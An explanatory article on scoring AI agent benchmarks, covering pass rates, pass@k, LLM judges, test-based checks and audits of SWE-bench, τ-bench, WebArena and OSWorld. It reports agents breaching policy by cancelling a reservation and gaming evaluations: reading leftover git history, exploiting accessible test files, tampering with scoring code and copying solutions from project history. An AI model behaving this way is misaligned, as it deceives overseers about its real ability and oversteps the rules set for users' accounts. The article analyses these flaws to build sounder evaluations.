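# How LLM agent benchmarks are scored: success rates, partial credit and LLM judges

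## What goes into an agent benchmark score

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, such as systems that book flights, repair software or operate a web browser. The published result is usually a single number, which developers use to compare systems and track progress over time. That number depends both on the system under test and on what the benchmark's designers chose to record, check and average.

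An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model observations and carries out the actions it chooses. The agent acts through tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a flight search or a database update. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) similarly divides an agent into a model, its tools and a harness, another word for the scaffold. A benchmark score therefore depends on the whole agent, not just the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed grading faults and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold.

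A task consists of an instruction and a starting situation for the agent, plus criteria for success. The environment is whatever the agent can inspect or change while it works, such as files, websites, a database or, sometimes, a simulated customer. A run is one attempt at a task. Its trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages and actions and the environment's responses. A grader gives the run a verdict or a score. Graders can be people, code, or LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade a run from a record of it.

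### From instruction to score

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of customer-service work that includes 50 airline tasks. The airline environment is a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with six tools for reading it and six for changing it. A second language model plays the customer, and a written policy sets out what the airline allows.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents on these tasks and examined one run closely. In that run, a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The agent should refuse, because the policy permits cancellation only under certain conditions and nothing in the conversation establishes them. Instead, the agent, built on OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini model, calls the cancellation tool. The call succeeds because the airline's tools do not check eligibility; the policy leaves that to the agent,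 as Cao (2026) points out in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*. The database now shows a cancelled reservation, and the conversation ends politely.

The benchmark's own grader is an outcome check, meaning code that tests the final state, file or answer. It compares the database after the run, along with any actions the task requires, against an answer key. The key for this task contains no database changes, so the cancelled reservation is a mismatch and the run fails. Im's LLM judge is given the customer's background and the transcript with its tool calls, but not the answer key or the policy. It passes the run. The outcome check and the judge agreed on only 56.2% of 2,160 runs in the study.

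A pass becomes a 1 and a fail a 0, and averaging produces the score. In the notation of Milletarì and Kundu, an agent that attempts task *i* *N* times and passes *Cᵢ* times has a pass rate on that task of

*pᵢ* = *Cᵢ* / *N*

and the success rate over *M* tasks is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ) / *M*.

Im ran each airline task three times per configuration, so each airline score is an average over 150 runs. Suppose the agent passes the cancellation task once in three attempts. Changing one failing verdict to a pass raises that task's score from 1/3 to 2/3 and the overall score by two-thirds of a percentage point. That is a small change, but graders tend to repeat their mistakes. Among 300 airline runs without added safeguards, 58 included a database change that the task did not call for. A grader that passed all 58 could raise the score by as much as 19 percentage points.

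Some benchmarks award a fraction of the score for a partly completed task. Others use several graders for one task and, as Anthropic explains, require the agent either to pass every grader or to reach a threshold on a weighted total.

### Goal, rules and quality

The graders of the cancellation run disagree partly because "success" can mean that the agent reached the goal, kept the rules, or did the work well. Descript, whose agent edits video, built its tests around three similar criteria, which Anthropic lists as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well".

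The agent cancelled the reservation as the customer wanted, but broke the airline's policy to do so. The quality of its work is harder to judge. The conversation was smooth, but the agent cancelled without establishing that the conditions for cancelling were met, which a careful employee would have checked first. Whether the agent achieved the goal depends on whose goal counts. Under Im's guideline for human annotators, a task is correct when the agent properly handles a legitimate request or turns down an illegitimate one. By that standard, the agent missed the goal, although the customer got what they asked for.

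Under the same guideline, an agent that confirms a permitted change with the customer but applies it to the wrong item has failed the task without breaching policy. Anthropic reports that on a τ²-bench flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a policy loophole that left the customer better off, but the benchmark recorded a failure. Researchers who want to distinguish such cases use an outcome score for whether the agent achieved the user's goal and a process score for how well it acted, regardless of the result.

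It can also be debatable whether an agent followed the rules. Cao audited the airline policy clause by clause and found that 7 of the 50 tasks depend on passages with more than one defensible reading. For example, the policy lets passengers with basic-economy tickets upgrade their cabin, and it lets passengers in other cabins change their flights, but it does not specify whether a basic-economy passenger may upgrade and then change flights. Some agents try this and others refuse, and the answer key accepts only one of these responses. A revised version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, left the clause unchanged and rewrote individual tasks, so that one task now permits upgrading and then changing flights, and another forbids it. The cancellation task is not among the seven, so it is a fairly clear example of a broken rule.

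### Why agents are harder to grade than single answers

Grading a multiple-choice test only requires comparing one letter with another. An agent is harder to grade because it may produce a message, a program or a set of edited files, and it works in an environment that has its own faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound score. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test, and the grader should pass the agent if and only if it completed the task.

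The airline tasks of the original τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, did not meet the condition about ability. Some were deliberately impossible, and a correct agent would refuse them and leave the database unchanged. The outcome check that correctly fails the agent in the cancellation run could therefore pass an agent that did nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned empty responses, and it scored 38%, ahead of a GPT-4o agent at 35%. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page also lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems in grading or specification.

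Agents can also reach the same result by many routes. One agent may look up the customer before the reservation, another may do the reverse, and a third may ask a question that makes one of the lookups unnecessary. Anthropic advises against grading by a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. But grading only the result can miss side effects. An agent might rebook the right flight but also delete a second reservation, and a check of only the new booking would pass it. Zhu and colleagues recommend that checks on the final state also cover the parts of the environment that the task gives no reason to change.

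Long transcripts may also be cut before an LLM judge receives them. For the 120 runs that Im gave to human annotators, the full transcripts had a median length of 11,797 characters and a maximum of 26,195. The main LLM judge received at most the first 600 characters of each tool result, and the software removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters, which affected 57 of the runs. Restoring the missing text made little difference to this judge's accuracy, so truncation does not explain its errors here. Truncation remains a risk when the removed text contains the fact that decides a case, such as a fare class or an identity check.

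An agent can pass or fail because of the test environment rather than its own skill, and a bare pass or fail does not distinguish the two. Earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues reported that rate limits on the websites in WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, prevented agents from finishing. Anthropic warns that a shared shortage, such as too little memory, can make several runs fail together. Repeating the task then adds much less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. Leftover data can also help an agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (a log of changes to code) from previous attempts.

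### Measuring the grader

To find out how far to trust a grader, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts they treat as correct. These usually come from experts or from executed tests. Take a hypothetical LLM judge and 200 runs, half of which truly succeeded:

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge accepts | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 80 | 90 |
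| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The false positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that the grader accepts, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of truly successful runs that it rejects, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded, here 90 of 110, or 82%. Published figures may use a different denominator. Im's "false pass" figures, for instance, are shares of all runs, which would give the judge in the table a rate of 10% (20 of 200) instead of 20%.

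The judge agrees with the reference labels on 170 of the 200 runs, or 85%. Raw agreement of this kind flatters a grader when most runs end the same way. If 90% of runs succeed, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*pₐ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₐ* is the observed agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge accepts a run and how often the labels mark one as a success. In the table the judge accepts 55% of runs and the labels mark 50% as successes, so *pₑ* is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is what the judge that accepts every run gets.

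Kappa can be low even when two raters rarely differ, because chance agreement rises when both give the same label to most runs. The same effect lowered kappa when Im's two annotators labelled runs for policy compliance. After they met to clarify the criterion and labelled the runs again, their raw agreement rose from 0.650 to 0.742, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306 because both now answered "compliant" more often.

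The Youden index is simpler. It is the true positive rate (the share of truly successful runs that the grader accepts) minus the false positive rate. For the judge in the table, it is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, which equals kappa only because exactly half the runs succeeded. An index of 0 means that the grader accepts failed runs at the same rate as successful ones, so its verdicts carry no information.

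Now give the same judge a weaker agent, one that succeeds in a tenth of its runs. Out of 200 runs, 20 are successes and 180 are failures. The judge still accepts 90% of the successes, which is 18 runs, and 20% of the failures, which is 36. Its precision is 18 out of 54, or 33%. The two error rates and the Youden index have not moved, though kappa has dropped to about 0.40. In general, if *s* is the agent's true success rate, *t* the judge's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate,

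precision = *s* × *t* / (*s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *f*).

The judge still accepts a fifth of failed runs, but the weaker agent produces more of them. Precision measured on strong agents or easy tasks therefore does not carry over to weak agents or hard tasks. If a developer collected the weaker agent's accepted runs as examples of good work, two-thirds of them would be failures.

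## Checking success with code

An outcome check takes few resources to run, needs no human reviewer and grades every agent by the same standard, so most well-known agent benchmarks use one. The drawback is that the code inspects only what its author chose to inspect, and nothing else the agent did can affect the result.

### Hidden tests

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report problems as "issues" and developers propose changes as "pull requests". *SWE-bench* (2023) draws on 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects, each with the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. It never sees the tests. The grading software then works in four steps:

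1. It applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project.
2. It runs the tests that failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it, which SWE-bench labels FAIL_TO_PASS. These check that the patch resolves the issue.
3. It runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, labelled PASS_TO_PASS. These check that the patch has not broken something else.
4. It passes the run only if every test in both sets passes.

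A patch that fixes most of a bug but fails one test scores the same as no patch, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) states.

Some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues were too vague to solve. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard part of new model announcements, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

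Each test runs the patched code on particular inputs and compares the results with expected values, so it doesn't show whether the code works on other inputs. Zhu and colleagues describe a bug in the plotting library seaborn, in a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values when some values are missing. An IBM agent's patch dropped the missing values from the x and y columns separately, then raised an error if the columns no longer had the same length. The patch passed because the test blanks out the same rows in both columns, but it doesn't work when a row has an x value and no y value.

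*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much the tests miss. The researchers planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in patched code from 271 SWE-bench Verified problems, and the benchmark's tests caught 77.1% of them. Tests that the agents wrote during their runs caught 22.7% of the bugs the benchmark's tests missed.

### Target states

τ-bench grades customer-service agents by the state in which they leave a database. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the score of a run is

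*r* = *r*₁ × *r*₂

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the target state. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text on a list of required answers. Since the factors multiply, the agent needs both.

In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The answer key contains one database change (the return of the bottle) and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look things up in any order and phrase its replies in any way.

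This only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore kept rewriting the customer's instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved.

The check compares the whole database, so it catches any unwanted change there, but it covers very little of the conversation. An agent that quotes "54.04" as the saving from the wrong option still passes the string search, and an agent that processes the return without asking the customer to confirm still gets a 1, although the shop's policy requires confirmation. Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

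### Answers, pages and desktops

*WebArena* (2023) sets agents 812 tasks on working copies of websites. Some tasks ask for information and others for a change to a site, so the benchmark needs several kinds of check. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses them, defines them along these lines:

| Check | Passes the run when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| exact_match | the answer is identical to the key | rejects a correct answer in other words |
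| must_include | the key appears anywhere in the answer | ignores whatever else the answer contains |
| fuzzy_match | a language model finds the answer equivalent to the key | inherits the model's mistakes |
| url_match | the browser ends on the right address | ignores what the agent did on the way |
| program_html | chosen elements of a page hold the expected content | ignores changes everywhere else |

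The last of these is the closest to τ-bench's database comparison, but much narrower. After the run, the code uses a locator, which identifies an element on a web page, to extract one piece of content and compare it with the key, so it misses side effects elsewhere on the site.

Each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, has its own script that inspects the relevant files, settings or pages after the agent finishes. Here too, an agent could do additional damage and still pass, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

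### When the check accepts a failure

Zhu and colleagues' two conditions for a sound score are *task validity*, a match between an agent's ability and its completion of the task, and *outcome validity*, a match between completion and the grader's verdict. The seaborn test lacks outcome validity because it passes a patch that does not fix the bug. A task that an agent can complete by doing nothing lacks task validity.

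They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One question is whether the target covers every state a successful agent could reach, and another is whether a trivial change could satisfy the check. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed with the list, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

The do-nothing agent that scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks scores 6% on the retail tasks. An agent that prints out the entire database scores slightly higher, at 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks are checked only for text that the printout is bound to contain. Repeating the runs does not reveal the problem, because each agent does the same thing every time. Running a trivial agent is an easy way to find such flaws, but only GAIA, of the ten benchmarks, had published results for one.

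The largest error that Zhu and colleagues found in a coding benchmark's tests was in KernelBench, in which agents write fast routines for graphics chips. KernelBench runs the agent's routine and a correct one on the same random numbers and compares the outputs. The arrays' dimensions and layout in memory never change, so a routine that fails with other dimensions or layouts can pass. In some tasks, changing the numbers doesn't change the correct output either. One task subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with zero. If every input is between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a routine that returns zero without reading its input passes.

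To measure the error, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini model look for flaws in a sample of routines and write tests to expose them. They checked the new tests by hand and ran them on all the routines from an earlier study. The results showed that KernelBench's own check had overstated the share of correct routines by 31 percentage points. All of those routines came from one system, so another agent's score could be off by more or less.

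In WebArena the overestimate was smaller, between 1.4 and 5.2 percentage points. Some of it comes from must_include, which accepts a correct answer even when it is surrounded by irrelevant text. The rest comes from fuzzy_match, which uses a language model to judge answers. In one task, the agent has to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the language model accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. It also accepted empty replies to questions whose correct answer was "N/A".

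CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, shows how a check can measure a sign of success instead of success itself. One type of attack works by making a database pause, and the code checked for it by searching the database's log for the pause command. But the command could appear in the log without running. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points until Zhu and colleagues helped correct it.

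Agents can benefit from all of these flaws without trying to, but a weak grader also allows deliberate cheating. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, left its test files accessible to the agent, so an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley showed that an agent could make the scoring code of several benchmarks report success on unsolved tasks.

### When the check rejects a success

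In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team verified any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that require implementation details the issue does not mention. OpenAI's example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show type hints, the labels programmers use to mark what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests crash before they check any behaviour.

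In another 18.8%, the tests cover functionality that the description leaves out. A pull request for sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues in one function, and its tests cover all three. The SWE-bench task describes only the last of them, in which the function misses zero as a solution to certain equations. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of problems had various other faults.

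The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. A faulty test can make a capable model keep failing, so the sample was bound to contain more than its share of faulty tests. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362, but o3 solved those reliably, so tests that reject correct patches should be rarer among them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated that between 5% and 10% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed, which OpenAI's count suggests is too low.

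OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks with the same style of grading. A day later, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged developers not to switch. The post audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found many tests that barely checked the required feature. In one task, the code must let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task has a test that wrongly expects the operator "is not one of" to return "false" for the number 3 and a list that does not contain 3.

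Later in 2026 OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it screened all 731 public tasks with an automated filter that flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate is a share of the whole benchmark, although any broken tasks the filter missed would raise it.

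Some tests are too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test requires two. Other tests are too lax, and the reviewers disagreed most about these. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

Checks on web pages can also stop working when the pages change. Thirteen of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section depended on live websites that had since changed their layout or addresses, so the scripts looked for elements that no longer existed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. Thirteen tasks are 28% of 46, so the estimate implies that the agent would otherwise have passed all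 13.

The scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld, still reject many successful runs. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 of its tasks and compared the scripts' verdicts with human ones. The scripts passed 55.9% of the runs, or about 202, while the human evaluators judged about 66% successful, ten points more. The paper doesn't report the human figure, but it can be calculated from the results for the paper's agentic judge, an LLM judge that can use tools to gather evidence. This judge accepted 94.4% of the 202 runs that the scripts passed, or about 191. Those were 79.2% of all the runs it accepted, so it accepted about 241. The human evaluators judged 94.0% of these 241 successful, or about 227, which was 95.2% of all the runs they judged successful. That gives a total of about 238 successful runs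 out of 361.

The same calculation for a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, gives a true success rate of roughly 28% to 31%, compared with the 22.4% reported by the scripts. These gaps between reported and true rates are net differences, so the scripts could have wrongly rejected more runs than the gaps suggest if they also accepted some failures. AgentRewardBench, a study of web agents, also found that rule-based checks under-report success.

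Designers have begun to screen for such faults. WebArena-Verified is a repaired release of WebArena with audited tasks and answers. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes its checks as fully deterministic. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a new bug-fixing benchmark, requires that any reasonable fix pass the hidden tests. Its screening rejects tests that check for the exact wording of an error message, for instance, or for a two-part version number when a three-part one would be equally correct.

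### What passing the tests leaves out

Even a flawless test only shows that code works. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted the figure for how strict they were.

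METR needed that adjustment because maintainers are not a perfect standard either. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its patches. On this scale, agents scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

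Grader error explains only part of this gap. In some cases the patch did not resolve the issue or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. In many others the maintainers objected to the code's quality, which SWE-bench's tests were not designed to measure. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

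METR's earlier and smaller *Research Update* (2025) estimated how much work remains after an agent's patch passes the tests. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core functionality. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do these tasks from scratch, so the agent's work was of some use.

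Agents also make edits that the task doesn't need. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* examined such edits in SWE-bench Verified patches. Of the 3,559 edits that the researchers probed, 89% changed how the program behaves, for example by raising an error on inputs close to the tested ones. The benchmark does not grade these edits, so they do not lower an agent's score.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected correct patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This isn't directly comparable with the much worse result of OpenAI's audit, which looked at whether tests could reject a correct patch, not whether they had, and used problems chosen for their difficulty. Most patches that fail a faulty test may be wrong anyway. With only 27 issues in METR's sample, the true rate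 could be almost one in five.

### Why errors matter more near the top

Faulty tests do little harm to the scores of weak agents, which fail most tasks on their own account. They matter far more for strong ones. Let *s* be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, and let *b* be the share of tasks whose tests reject every correct solution. If the broken tasks are no harder than the rest, then

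score = *s* × (1 − *b*)

and the share of recorded failures that are really successes is

*s* × *b* / (1 − *s* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose that 5% of tasks have broken tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that truly solves half the tasks scores 47.5%, and broken tests cause about one in twenty of its recorded failures. If the agent truly solves 96%, it scores 91.2%, and broken tests cause more than half of its recorded failures. Broken tests also make progress look slower than it is. If developers halve an agent's true failure rate from 8% to 4%, its recorded failure rate falls by less than a third, from 12.6% to 8.8%.

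Wrongly accepted runs have the opposite pattern and inflate the scores of weak agents most, since those fail more often. Even so, they can disturb the top of a ranking, where agents are often only a point or two apart. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass about 5% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks with incorrect patches. This raised scores by only about two percentage points, but it put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong place. (An appendix to the same paper gives 41%.)

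SWE-bench Verified had reached this stage by the time of OpenAI's audit. If no agent could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Some models did pass them, though, and OpenAI found evidence that they had already seen some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project in question. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the issue for at least some tasks. A higher score near the ceiling may therefore mean that a model has seen more of the answers.

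SWE-Bench Pro ran into similar problems within months. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include passes on at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark in mid-June after finding that some models had copied the solution from the project's history of changes, The Decoder reports. The firm replaced it with another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, and its ranking changed. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, although neither agent had changed.

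## Success rates over repeated runs

A success rate is an average of verdicts on individual runs, so errors in those verdicts affect it. Even if every verdict were right, evaluators would still have to decide which runs to count, how often to repeat each task and how to combine the repeats. Agents also rarely do the same thing twice, so every score depends partly on chance.

### Which runs count

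A run can crash because a server failed, or end early because the agent reached a limit on time, steps or cost. Suppose that out of an agent's 100 runs, 60 pass, 20 finish but fail, 10 time out and 10 crash. The success rate is 60% if the evaluators count every run, 67% if they leave out the crashes, and 75% if they leave out the timeouts too.

Evaluators usually exclude runs that fail because of the infrastructure (the machines, networks and model services behind the test) and count those that fail because of the agent. *Group of Skills* (2026), which tests ways for agents to look up stored instructions, excludes API outages and environment crashes but counts timeouts as failures.

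A time limit makes speed part of the test. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Terminal-Bench still grades the work left by agents that time out, and 11.8% of those runs passed, but timeouts made up more than half of all failures. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, the Codex scaffold scored about 20 points higher than the simpler Terminus-2 scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers extended the time limits up to 32-fold, so Terminus-2 had mainly been slower rather than less capable. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since given every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

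Fault is harder to assign when a run exceeds its memory limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of memory and processing power. Under the strictest, the system killed any run that exceeded the task's resource specification even briefly, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs. With no cap, these errors fell to 0.5% and the score rose by 6 points.

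Fewer crashes explain only part of that rise. As resources rose to three times the specified amount, errors fell to 2.1% but the score barely changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose faster than errors fell, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages and run out of memory before writing the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, counts running out of memory as the agent's failure.

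*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that maintain computer systems, instead uses the timing of a failure to decide whether to repeat a run. Its evaluators rerun anything that fails before the agent starts work and grade whatever happens afterwards. An agent that damages its environment so badly that the grader cannot run gets zero, because otherwise it could get another try by breaking the test.

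Evaluators can replace a crashed run or drop it. *Accelerate Bench* reports 768 scored runs for eight agents, along with 215 unscored runs in which the model's API kept failing and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled. Its evaluators chose which runs to count by completion time and status, never by score. This prevents them from picking favourable runs, but some bias could remain. If long runs are more likely to crash and to fail the task, the replacements will succeed more often than the crashed runs would have.

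Dropping runs makes a success rate less certain. Buchanan and colleagues filtered out about 27% of their Terminal-Bench runs as infrastructure failures. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining runs, its success rate over all of them could be anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending on how the missing ones would have ended. Readers can judge this uncertainty only if evaluators publish the coverage, which is the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, reports that 2,062 of the 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments received a score.

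Leaving timed-out runs out of the average can reverse a conclusion. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents find and operate specialist scientific models, and averaged scores only over runs that finished in time. For the small and medium-sized language models, a longer time limit raised the share of finished runs but lowered the average score. The researchers suggest that the extra time let agents pursue a poor approach until they had something to submit. If unfinished runs had counted as zero, the extra time might have looked helpful. The paper reports completion rates separately, so readers can see both effects.

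Missing runs can also change how much each task counts. The standard success rate averages within each task first, so every task has equal weight. Pooling all runs gives every run equal weight, so the two rates can differ when some tasks have more runs than others. If an agent passes 9 of 10 runs on an easy task and neither of 2 runs on a hard one, it scores 75% by run and 45% by task. When crashes mostly affect hard tasks, pooling gives easy tasks more weight.

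### At least one success, or all of them

The success rate is also called pass@1 because it estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds. With repeated runs, evaluators can also estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed.

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make *k* attempts and see whether any of them succeeds, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead made 200 attempts at each programming problem and calculated the average over every possible group of *k*. If *C* of *N* runs succeed, the estimate for one task is

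pass@k = 1 − (*N* − *C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*)

where (*a* choose *k*) is the number of different groups of *k* runs that one can pick from *a* runs, or zero if *a* is smaller than *k*. The fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench and estimate it from the share of groups that contain only successes:

pass^k = (*C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*)

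The benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. Take three tasks with four runs each:

| Task | Successes | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Average | | 0.583 | 0.778 | 0.389 |

Four runs form six pairs. On task B, five pairs include at least one success (0.833), and one consists of two successes (0.167).

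Pass^2 is 0.389 here, which is higher than the square of the average success rate (0.583² = 0.340). The square is the chance of two successes when each run is on a task picked at random, whereas pass^2 is based on two runs of the same task. A task that the agent has passed once is probably one of its easier ones, so the agent is more likely than average to pass it again.

Squaring each task's rate before averaging does not work either, because it allows the same successful run to be drawn twice. It gives 0.25 for task B, and Milletarì and Kundu show that its estimates are too high on average. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that putting the observed success rate *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives a biased estimate of pass@k.

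With real agents the differences can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on the DeepSWE-preview model, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. It solved some tasks dependably and others almost never. If every task had been equally hard for it, the same pass@1 would have meant a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%.

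### Which figure answers which question

Pass@1 suits a user who needs a single request to work, while pass@k suits one who can make several attempts and tell which one succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best attempt. One of their models solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose an attempt, but only 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Retrying is also risky when an agent acts on real accounts, because a failed attempt may already have cancelled someone's flight.

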